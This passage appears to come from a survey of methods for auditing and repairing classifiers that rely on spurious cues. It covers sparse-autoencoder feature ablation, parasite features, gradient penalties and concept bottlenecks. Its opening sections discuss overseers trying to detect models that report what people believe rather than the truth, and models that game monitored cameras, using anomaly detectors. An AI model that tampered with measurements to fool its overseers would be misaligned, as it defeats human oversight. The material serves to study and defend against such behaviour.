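Marks expects SHIFT to fail on the problem that most interests him, which is distinguishing the truthful model from the model that reports what well-informed people believe. SHIFT could probably rank the features that matter to each model, but a person would then have to decide whether a given feature represents "true" or "true according to smart humans". People interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and both features would be active together on every input they can check. The overseer would therefore be unable to tell the features apart, as with the models.

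The biographies task avoided this because its features were much easier to understand than its classifiers' behaviour. A feature for "she" is obvious at a glance. The method is therefore most promising where an unacceptable model must represent something that an acceptable one has no need for. If a question-answering model's choice of answer depended on a feature for how clever the questioner seems, that would be a warning sign even if nobody could identify its feature for truth. (Using the same feature to decide how to phrase the answer might be harmless.)

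Marks's preferred example is measurement tampering. Two models are asked whether a diamond is still in a vault monitored by cameras. One predicts whether the diamond is there, and the other predicts what the cameras will show. Their answers match until someone interferes with a camera. The second model must represent the cameras on every input, and checking whether an answer depends on cameras is much easier than checking whether a feature represents truth.

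He also hopes researchers will learn to interpret a feature by its role in the network, meaning which features feed into it and which it affects. Two features active on the same inputs could still have different causes and effects. Interpreting features by role would be an advance on reading example passages, but it requires reliable ways to establish what a feature does inside the network.

### A causal test that credits an unused feature

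*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a popular kind of intervention for establishing a feature's role can make a model appear to use a feature that it does not use.

One test runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. It copies one component of the source's internal activation into the base's, lets the model finish, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. The component can be a direction in the activation space rather than a single neuron, and a method called distributed alignment search looks for a direction that makes the test succeed.

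Suppose a language model correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but doesn't connect its output to anything, so the altered model behaves exactly like the original. Now suppose someone proposes the false explanation that the model uses "is" for men and "are" for women.

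Write the activation as (gender, number), where a positive number value produces "are". Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so let their activations be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). The search can choose a direction halfway between the gender and number axes. Copying the woman's value along that diagonal into the man's sentence adds (1, 1) to its activation:

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The number value is now positive and the model writes "are". The intervention has turned a difference in gender into a difference in number, along a path the model never uses when it runs normally. Under the test, this result would count as evidence for the false explanation.

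Sutter and colleagues call such a direction a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, even if the model never connects the two. They then found such features in real models without adding any neurons. In Pythia-1B, the test linked the subject's gender to the verb's number, which is not a rule English speakers follow.

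Their other main example is more worrying because the explanation sounds sensible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed that language models might do the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activation that appeared to hold the carried 1. When they replaced it with the same part from a sum with nothing to carry, the model answered 81 instead of 91.

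They then removed that part of the activation. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.12 percent on average. The model could evidently add without the part that seemed to represent the carried one. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use it, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

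SHIFT ablates features rather than copying them, so this problem does not directly affect it. Copying shows that editing a feature can change the output, while ablation tests whether the model's normal behaviour depends on that feature. Sutter and colleagues only speculate that an autoencoder might merge an unused signal and a steering direction into a single misleading feature. Ablation can instead miss a feature that the model does use. If a model has two routes to the same answer, removing either one may change nothing, as with the classifier that accepted either a marker or a film border.

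An overseer should therefore ask for more than one successful edit. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and graded the evidence that can support such claims. They count an edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature plays a given role in the model. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative routes and checks that the edit itself did no unrelated damage. One such check is to subtract only the chosen feature's contribution:

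x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

This leaves the autoencoder's error term in place. Replacing the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction would also delete the error term, and the resulting damage could be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

### Asking only whether an output arose in the usual way

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to oversee advanced AI, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for cases like the vault. This method does not require interpreting features. The overseer collects a trusted set of inputs on which the model's answers are known to be right for acceptable reasons. For each new input, a detector estimates whether the model produced its answer in the same way as on the trusted set. If the model's answer is that the diamond is safe, but its internal activity is unlike anything seen on trusted inputs where the diamond was safe, the overseer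 investigates.

A simple detector records the average activation μ on the trusted set, and how the activations vary and move together, summarised in a matrix Σ. It then scores a new activation h by its distance from normal:

distance(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

The detector gives more weight to a change of a given size in directions where trusted activations hardly vary. It needs unlabelled inputs from outside the trusted set, so it suits the relaxed version of Marks's problem better than the hard one.

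Results so far are mixed. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built datasets with text versions of the vault problem. Their best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but were far from perfect.

Other tests have used "quirky" language models, which researchers train to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the question. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), who introduced these models, reported that an anomaly detector could flag the untruthful answers with an AUC of about 0.95. Johnston, Chakravarty and Belrose (2025) then tried a wide range of detectors on more such models. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. An overseer would not know in advance which detector to trust, because choosing one by its results requires examples of the errors it is supposed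 to find.

A detector can also raise an alarm over an unusual input, such as a question on a new subject, even if the model answered it acceptably. And if the model relied on the cue from the start, the detector has no examples of the model working without it to compare against. The biographies classifier used gender on every training example, so a detector that treated those examples as trusted would raise no alarm when the classifier sorted a new biography by its pronouns.

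## Retraining a classifier to use accepted features

An overseer who finds that a classifier relies on a spurious cue may want to repair the classifier instead of discarding it. SHIFT does this by switching off features inside the network, but a person must first find and interpret those features. Ross and colleagues proposed a method that needs only a mask marking the parts of the input the model should not use. Training then penalizes the model for responding to those parts. Researchers have since built many variants, but there is still disagreement about whether this kind of training changes what a model relies on or mainly changes how its explanations look.

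### The loss, term by term

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For one training example, the loss of Ross and colleagues is

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards right answers, as in ordinary training. Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the model's probability for class k. The term is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability.

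The second term penalizes the model for relying on the wrong reasons. Aⱼ is 1 if the mask marks feature j as one the model should not rely on in this example, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient of the model's summed log-probabilities, and squaring it makes positive and negative gradients count equally.

The third term discourages large weights θᵢ, a common precaution against overfitting. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms matter. Training sums the first two terms over all examples.

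Suppose a two-class logistic model gives the brightness of a hospital marker a weight of 2, and the mask forbids the marker. If p is the predicted probability of pneumonia, the derivative is

∂/∂x [log p + log(1 − p)] = 2(1 − 2p)

For a film with p = 0.9 this is 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6, so the penalty is 2.56 before λ₁ scales it. For a film with p = 0.5 the penalty is zero, whatever the weight. Yet the marker matters most there, since a small change in its brightness changes the probability nearly three times as much as at p = 0.9. This does little harm in a logistic model, because all films share one weight and the penalty on confident films reduces it. A neural network can respond differently to different films, so reducing the marker's influence on confident films may not reduce it on uncertain ones.

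The loss discourages forbidden features but does not reward accepted ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because the gradient for an accepted feature should often be small, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked parts of the input, since people may mark them imprecisely.

### Decoy digits and tied rules

Their best-known test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary network classified 96 percent of the test digits correctly. The researchers then made a variant called Decoy MNIST by adding a small grey square to a random corner of each picture. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The same network scored 99.6 percent on the training pictures but 55 percent on the test pictures. When the mask covered the squares, the penalty restored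 test accuracy to its level without decoys.

A second test used 25-pixel colour images in which two rules always agreed. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising their use of the corners made them switch to the top-row rule, but this required masks on about 1,000 examples, or 5 percent of the data. When the researchers included examples with masks in every training batch, 50 such examples were enough, or about 0.2 percent of the data. With weaker penalties or fewer masks, the networks often used a mixture of both rules, so an overseer should not assume that a partly successful repair has stopped a model from using the unwanted rule.

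Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. On their data, a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a far larger value the model did no better than guessing. In the logistic example, the model could reduce the penalty to zero by predicting 0.5 for every film.

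### Training several models and letting an expert choose

Sometimes nobody knows what to mask. For these cases, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called "find another explanation":

1. Train a model without a mask.
2. In each training example, mark the features with the largest input gradients. The researchers often marked those with at least 67 percent of the largest value, usually 2 to 5 percent of all features.
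3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked features, add its own largest gradients to the mask, and repeat.
4. Stop when accuracy drops or the explanations no longer change, and show the models to an expert.

On the coloured pictures, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had low accuracy and noisy explanations, as expected, because there was no third rule. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without decoys, although nobody had marked the decoy squares. Some later models used the squares again.

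Unlike ordinary training, the procedure gives an overseer a set of accurate models that differ in their reasons. But it penalises good reasons as readily as bad ones, so if the first model relied on the lungs, the second might well rely on the marker. An expert therefore has to recognise the acceptable model from its gradients, and the user study of dog-breed classifiers suggests that people are poor at this when they don't know what to look for.

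### Cues that a mask cannot separate

A mask works well when the unwanted cue is a square in a corner, but not when the cue is in the same pixels as the accepted feature. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) gave each MNIST digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. Masking the digit would have hidden its shape as well as its colour.

Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), scores groups of features rather than single ones. It works through the network layer by layer and splits the output into β, the part due to a chosen group S, and a remainder. The training loss then includes

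λ Σ over S of |β(S) − target(S)|

where the target is zero for a group the model should ignore. For the coloured digits, the researchers penalised the contributions of single pixels, because one pixel can show colour but not shape.

*Learning to Look* later tackled the same two problems without human masks. It uses a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, to indicate where the digit is. The first three rows below come from Rieger and colleagues, and the last from *Learning to Look* (2025):

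| Training | Decoy square, test accuracy | Colour, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 99.0 | 0.2 |
| CDEP | 97.2 | 31.0 |
| Guidance from a vision-language model | 96.2 | 64.9 |

Guessing would score 10 percent, so a score of 0.2 percent means the network was still following the colour. CDEP and the newer method reduced that reliance but did not end it. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the pictures to grey would have solved this artificial problem.

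The researchers also tested CDEP on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a colourful patch next to them, while none of the malignant ones did. On test photographs without patches, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.87, training without the patch photographs reached 0.88, and CDEP reached 0.89. Removing the patch photographs therefore achieved half of CDEP's 0.02 gain. The gradient penalty scored only 0.75, but it needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and could not try many settings.

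These results don't cover the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, because the collection had no such images. A hospital could test this case counterfactually by pasting patches onto photographs of malignant lesions. It should also check the masks. The researchers detected patches automatically, partly by how far their colour differed from typical Caucasian skin, and this rule could fail on darker skin.

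The target for a feature's importance can be above zero. Rieger and colleagues trained a model on records used to predict reoffending and gave race and its interactions more importance, so that the model could learn how other features, such as age, differ between groups. The share of Black defendants wrongly rated as high-risk fell from 47 to 39 percent, compared with 44 percent for a model without race as an input. For white defendants, the share fell from 22 to 20 percent. An overseer who had listed race as a forbidden feature would have ruled out the model that wrongly rated the fewest defendants in both groups as high-risk.

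CDEP avoids the computationally intensive second derivatives that the gradient penalty requires. However, it needs a separate decomposition rule for each type of network layer, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns that this may prevent its use on attention-based networks, which include most current language models.

### Corrections from users and masks from other models

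In interactive correction, a user looks at explanations of individual predictions during training and marks what is wrong with them. The program turns each correction into a mask or new training examples. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) describes earlier work that converted people's feedback into counterexamples. For a hospital marker, these might be copies of the film with the marker painted out. Interactive correction spares people from marking the whole dataset, but they can correct only the problems that appear in the explanations.

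More recent methods get their guidance from other models. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes human-made masks as a bottleneck that vision-language models are rapidly removing. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Ma and Peng, 2024), GPT-4 wrote over 4,000 short reasons, such as the parts of an American robin, for recognising 1,000 kinds of object. Training a vision-language model to locate each reason separately, without human-made masks, improved its localisation by 7.5 percent.

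Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, used a vision-language system as a teacher. Given the word "bird" and a list of likely backgrounds, it produces a map of where the bird is in each training picture. The classifier has its own coarse heatmap, computed from its last convolutional layer. Training first uses labels alone, then adds a penalty for the difference between the two maps:

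loss = −log p(correct class) + λ · KL(teacher's map ‖ classifier's map)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the maps match. Yang tested this on Waterbirds, where most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. In one version, 5 percent of the training pictures break this pattern, and in the other none do. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Training | 5% of pictures break the pattern | None do |
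|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2 | 40.3 |
| Reweighting difficult examples | 90.4 | 38.4 |
| Earlier method with language guidance | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Yang's method | 87.1 | 84.8 |

Reweighting did best when some training pictures showed a bird against a mismatched background, because it could give those pictures more weight. It didn't help when there were no such pictures. Guidance about regions is therefore most valuable when bird and background always match, much as in the hard version of Marks's problem.

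The test in the second column is not quite that hard, though, because Yang chose the settings by performance on validation pictures in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. An overseer whose data all share the cue would have no such pictures. The Decoy MNIST result is somewhat reassuring, because the method still reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.8 percent with validation pictures from the training set, but the settings used there came from Waterbirds.

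The order of training greatly affected worst-group accuracy. When no pictures broke the pattern, using both terms from the start lowered it from 84.8 to 63.4 percent, and matching the maps first lowered it to 44.6 percent. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, suggest that one reason joint training can fail is that the two terms may push the weights in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

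A teacher's masks will contain mistakes. When Yang inverted 15 percent of the maps so that they pointed at the background, worst-group accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, to 84.0 percent. These errors were scattered, but a teacher that consistently included the water around ducks in its masks would teach the classifier to use water. Yang acknowledges that the classifier can inherit such biases.

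Hong, Chen and colleagues report a less encouraging result in *From Attribution to Action*, which compares sources of masks on eight sets of photographs. With masks from SAM, a general-purpose program that outlines objects, accuracy was lower than without guidance on six of the eight sets. They also tried using the brightness of each pixel as a mask, which gives the classifier no information about what is relevant. Accuracy was higher with this mask than with the SAM masks on six of the eight sets.

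Hong and colleagues therefore train a second network to produce the masks, which improved accuracy on six datasets compared with no guidance. But that network learns to mark whatever raises the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. If the classifier relies on a copyright tag, the mask will probably include the tag. An automatic mask adds information about acceptable reasons only if it comes from a source other than the classifier being corrected.

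### Random guidance that worked just as well

The success of brightness masks is consistent with *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020). In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about a picture. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions about sport, a model can often be right without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this reliance on common answers by making the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

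Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both used human judgements of which parts of a picture matter, and penalised the model when its gradients disagreed with them. Researchers had credited the gain to models looking in the right places. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human scores reversed, so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and with random scores. The model scored 40.1 percent without any guidance. With guidance it scored:

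| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between kinds of guidance were not statistically significant. The researchers then dropped the guidance and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The penalty gave 48.9 percent when applied to only 1 percent of the training examples.

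They argue that all these penalties disrupt training enough for the model to forget which answers are common. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0 to about 74 percent with HINT and 76 with SCR. On a version of the dataset where common answers stayed the same, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent. Such a drop is not conclusive by itself, since any model that gives up a useful cue will lose accuracy wherever the cue still works. The random scores are much stronger evidence, because they contain no information about where to look.

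Human guidance had some effect on the gradients. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as badly grounded if the region that most affected it was not among the three most relevant regions. Human guidance gave the lowest rates of bad grounding, but they were still 70 percent for HINT and 80 percent for SCR. The models had come to rely less on common answers, but not much more on the relevant parts of the picture.

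### Does better guidance help?

Two later studies show that this result does not apply to all guidance. Ying, Hase and Bansal trained a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, to have small gradients for the unimportant ones, and to have gradients that match human judgements. On computer-generated scenes with precise masks, this training raised accuracy under changed answer patterns from 36.8 to 43.8 percent. Random guidance lowered it to 33.3 percent, so the content of the guidance mattered here.

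Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found a fault in the data behind many of these tests. The models received a list of objects detected by another program instead of the picture itself. In one large dataset, only 30 percent of the training questions had all the information needed to answer them. Guidance often pointed to an object the program had missed or mislabelled. On test questions with complete information and changed answer patterns, the method of Ying and colleagues added 1.7 points after ordinary training, but 6.3 points when Reich and Schultz supplied the missing objects during training. They found no consistent benefit on a second dataset, where the questions relied more on common sense and the masks were less exact.

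Better-looking explanations are no more reliable as evidence than accuracy. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate model's explanations agreed less with human judgements than the untreated model's did, with a rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.29. Across individual predictions, agreement with humans was associated with correct answers only when the explanation was also faithful.

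They also tested whether measuring if a model uses the right reasons helps predict how well it will do when conditions change. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy under changed conditions, and adding their measures did not improve this (0.852). These measures were a poor substitute for testing under new conditions, though an overseer may still care about a model's reasons for their own sake.

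### Checking something other than what training changed

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured accuracy, reliance and explanations separately. They placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added three kinds of cue: a coloured square, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. Penalties on attributions improved the agreement between heatmaps and the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy with randomised cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures showing only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but helped much less with the tint, which also covered the clothing.

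Even these gains are optimistic estimates, because the researchers tuned the strength of each penalty on the randomised test. Their finding agrees with the gradient penalty's weak results on skin lesions and coloured digits, and with Tao and Shokri's finding that it rarely beat ordinary training on small datasets.

A network can satisfy a gradient penalty and still rely on the cue. Suppose its output is flat when the marker is absent or bright, but rises steeply in between. If no training film has a half-visible marker, the gradient and the penalty are zero on every film, even though painting out the marker would still change the answer.

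A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that a model's reasons have changed in the intended way, and neither does a better score on the quantity that training targeted. The check has to measure something else:

| What training targeted | Weak evidence | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradients on the marker | Gradients on the marker are small | Add or remove the marker |
| Heatmaps that match the bird | The heatmap peaks on the bird | Put the same bird on another background |
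| Correct answers from the clothing alone | Correct answers from the clothing alone | Use full pictures with random backgrounds, or the background alone |

In Yang's study, the retrained classifier's heatmap peaked on the bird in 74.7 percent of pictures, compared with 46.5 percent after ordinary training. But the retraining had pushed the heatmap towards the bird, so worst-group accuracy is better evidence of which features the classifier uses. Dembinsky and colleagues subtract accuracy on the cue alone from accuracy on the clothing alone. For a model trained on clothing alone, only the accuracy on the cue is independent of the training. The same caution applies to rewarding language models for reasoning that appears faithful.

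Removing one cue does not establish what the model uses instead, as the question-answering models showed. Tao and Shokri more directly tested what their networks had learned to use, with new pictures that followed the intended rule but looked different. They trained the networks to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, highlighting the relevant area during training. They then tested them on pentagons made by cutting a vertical slice from the middle of each triangle.

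With 100 balanced training pictures, networks trained on labels alone classified 67.3 percent of the pentagons correctly, and those trained with the gradient penalty classified 60.5 percent correctly. Tao and Shokri's method reached 85.5 percent. It alternates between learning the labels and adjusting an added layer so that the features of the whole picture resemble those of the highlighted area. In another task, networks learned to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones, then had to tell triangles from circles. The method's advantage disappeared there when the training set had 1,000 pictures and only a tenth of them were foxes.

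An overseer who has a classifier retrained with an expert's masks should also ask for a second model trained the same way except with random masks of the same size. If both models improve equally, the expert's masks contributed nothing to the improvement.

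## Building accepted concepts into the model

With retraining, the overseer finds out only afterwards what the classifier has learned to use. A more ambitious approach is to decide in advance which concepts a prediction may depend on, and to build the model around them. If a knee X-ray could affect the predicted severity of arthritis only through "bone spurs", "narrow joint space" and a few other clinical findings, a doctor could read the model's reasons from those values, and a metal marker could not affect the prediction. Restricting a model in this way has proved much harder to guarantee than it seems.

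### From X-ray to findings to grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard version of this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A first network, g, turns the input x into a value for each concept on a list, such as 0.9 for "bone spurs". A second, f, often just a weighted sum, turns those values into a label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training requires examples for which someone has recorded both the true concepts c and the true label y. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's predictions only once the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

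L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_c(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L_y measures errors in the label, L_c measures errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes, such as wing colour, as the concepts. The jointly trained model identified about 80 percent of the birds, the independently trained model 76 percent, and an ordinary network about 82 percent. On knee X-rays, the joint model predicted severity from ten clinical findings with a typical error of 0.42 of a grade, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.44. At the time, these results suggested that a model could give readable reasons with little loss of accuracy.

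The design also lets a person correct a concept by hand. If g misses bone spurs that a radiologist can see, the radiologist changes that value and f recomputes the grade. In the knee experiment, correcting two findings per X-ray reduced the typical error to about 0.3. An overseer can also use a correction as a counterfactual test, since it is meant to change one concept and leave everything else unchanged.

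### How a correct concept can carry a cue

Suppose a pneumonia model has a single concept, "shadow on the lung", and g always detects it correctly, giving values above 0.5 when there is a shadow and below 0.5 when there isn't. But g gives a shadow 0.95 on a film with a metal marker and 0.75 on a film without one. If f learns to answer "pneumonia" only above 0.85, the model relies on the marker, even though every concept prediction is correct and f's only input is the shadow value.

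Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Joint training encourages it because any extra information that helps f lowers the loss. Independent training gives f much less opportunity to use leakage, since f learns from the true concepts, which contain no extra information.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two measures of leakage. Both depend on entropy, H(a), which is the uncertainty about a in bits, and on mutual information, I(a; b), which is how many bits of that uncertainty disappear on average when someone learns b. Concept-task leakage compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the label:

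CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

Suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, so the label has 1 bit of entropy. If a concept's true value matches the diagnosis 80 percent of the time, it carries about 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis. Suppose the predicted value carries 0.40 bits, as much as a yes-or-no finding that matches about 85 percent of the time. The leakage is then (0.40 − 0.28) / 1 = 0.12.

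Inter-concept leakage makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)))

Suppose the true values of "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space" share 0.10 bits of information, but the model's predicted values share 0.30 bits. If each predicted value has 1 bit of entropy, the leakage is 0.20. A radiologist who corrected the value for bone spurs would also overwrite some information about the joint space. In a model that sorted news articles by their text and pictures, Moreau and colleagues found that the two kinds of leakage tended to occur together, and that the concepts the model detected worst leaked the most information about the label.

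A score of zero does not prove that nothing has leaked, because both measures are net amounts. A predicted value that has lost 0.12 bits through detection errors and gained 0.12 bits from a marker has a concept-task leakage of zero. The measures also don't identify what leaked, so a score of 0.12 could come from a marker or from a real sign of disease that nobody put on the list.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. For example, the concept "top" cannot separate T-shirts from pullovers, so if a model with only that concept separates them, it must be getting information from somewhere else.

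### Whether there is a bottleneck at all

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the design. Training requires each value in the concept layer to predict its concept, but does not prevent the value from carrying other information about the input. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole input and still satisfy the training objective.

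They tested this on computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The models had to name the object's shape, but the listed concepts were properties such as colour and size, which are almost no help in naming a shape. A concept bottleneck model still named every shape correctly. Two variants that restrict what passes on from the concept layer named only 29.7 percent correctly.

Almudévar and colleagues also measured how much information the concept layer contained about properties missing from the list, beyond what the true concepts contained. In these pictures, the layer removed 18.1 percent of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, and 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about the orientation, which is irrelevant to the task.

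Their remedy adds a penalty to training that pulls each value towards one of two fixed points:

γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − t(cⱼ))², where t is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent

Here zⱼ is the value in the concept layer. If every value sat exactly on its fixed point, it could carry nothing except whether the concept was present. The table shows the leaked share of uncertainty about unlisted properties that help with the task, and the accuracy on the task, both in percent:

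| Model | Room pictures: leaked | Room pictures: accuracy | Everyday objects: leaked | Everyday objects: accuracy | Birds: leaked | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.5 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| With the strongest penalty | 0.0 | 30.1 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The ordinary bottleneck barely restricted the information when the images were photographs of birds and everyday objects. The penalty worked perfectly on the artificial pictures but removed only about a twentieth of the leakage on everyday objects. Almudévar and colleagues see the lower accuracy as a sign of success, because it means the predictions depend less on unlisted properties. An overseer who wants to know the reasons would probably agree, but should not assume that the penalty eliminates leakage on real photographs.

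Even if the penalty stopped leakage, it would restrict only what a concept's value contains, not how g computes it. If bone spurs are common at one clinic, g could learn to detect them partly from the border on that clinic's films. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites earlier heatmap studies which found that accurate concept detectors can rely on parts of the picture that do not show the concept. The methods for auditing classifiers therefore still apply, with "bone spurs" as the label to audit.

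### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this but thinks researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and few people will use it.

The proposed alternative is benign leakage, which has to meet two conditions. The first is sufficiency. The extra information R in the concept layer must contain whatever the input X reveals about the label Y beyond the listed concepts C:

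I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second is localisation, which requires each concept's own contribution to stay in the part of the layer that a correction changes. The model can then use the extra information without making corrections ineffective. To encourage localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the error in the predicted label after every concept has been set to its true value.

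On the bird photographs with only 22 listed concepts, a strict model identified 47.6 percent of the species. A leaky model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73.3 percent. The two detected the concepts about equally well. Both models ended with a weighted sum, and they shared an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared about 4.5, so by this measure the leaky model used the concepts in much the same way as a strict one.

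The five largest weights are a poor guide to the whole sum, however. Nearly all of the extra 26 points of accuracy must come from information outside the list, and hundreds of small weights can easily outweigh five large ones. The unnamed values could describe the shape of the beak or the water behind the bird. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn such shortcuts but does not address this concern, arguing that shortcuts affect all neural networks. That is true, but an overseer is likely to choose a concept bottleneck precisely to rule them out.

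Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a strict model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse two kinds of gap. In a strict model, the listed concepts completely determine the label, even if they are too few to get many birds right, whereas in a leaky model something not on the list may decide it. An overseer who mainly wants accuracy and the ability to make corrections could reasonably prefer the leaky model, but one who has to certify that only accepted features affect the label could not rely on the leaky model's concept values alone.

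A good response to corrections doesn't prove that a model reasons through its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the new training term to an ordinary network that had no bottleneck and wasn't trained to predict concepts, overwriting 22 of its neurons with true concept values. This network also learned to respond to corrections, even though most of its information could still bypass those neurons.

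### Corrections that make predictions worse

Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored a later paper that qualifies this argument, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). It proves that the two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help, by constructing cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as anyone likes, yet correcting a concept increases the average error by an arbitrarily large amount.

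For example, suppose bone spurs should add 2 points to a severity score. At one clinic nearly every patient has them, but g always misses them on that clinic's films, so the model learns to add 2 points for the clinic's film border instead. The score is right until a doctor corrects "no spurs" to "spurs". The model then adds 2 points for the spurs as well as 2 for the border, so the score is 2 points too high.

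A prediction that gets worse when a concept is corrected to its true value is therefore a useful warning sign. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the model may then have learned to rely on how its concept errors and its extra information occur together, much as other models learn spurious cues.

They tested how common the problem is with 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the training term that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But in 91.2 percent of the sequences, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the error lowered this share to 51.4 percent. Errors partway through a sequence matter because a doctor will usually correct a few findings rather than all of them.

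Those percentages count every increase, however small. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the largest increase in the loss averaged 0.0054, and the new penalty reduced it to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections was about 78 percent in each case. The harm on these photographs was common but small, and it was greater when the listed concepts explained less of the task.

### Robots with known reasons

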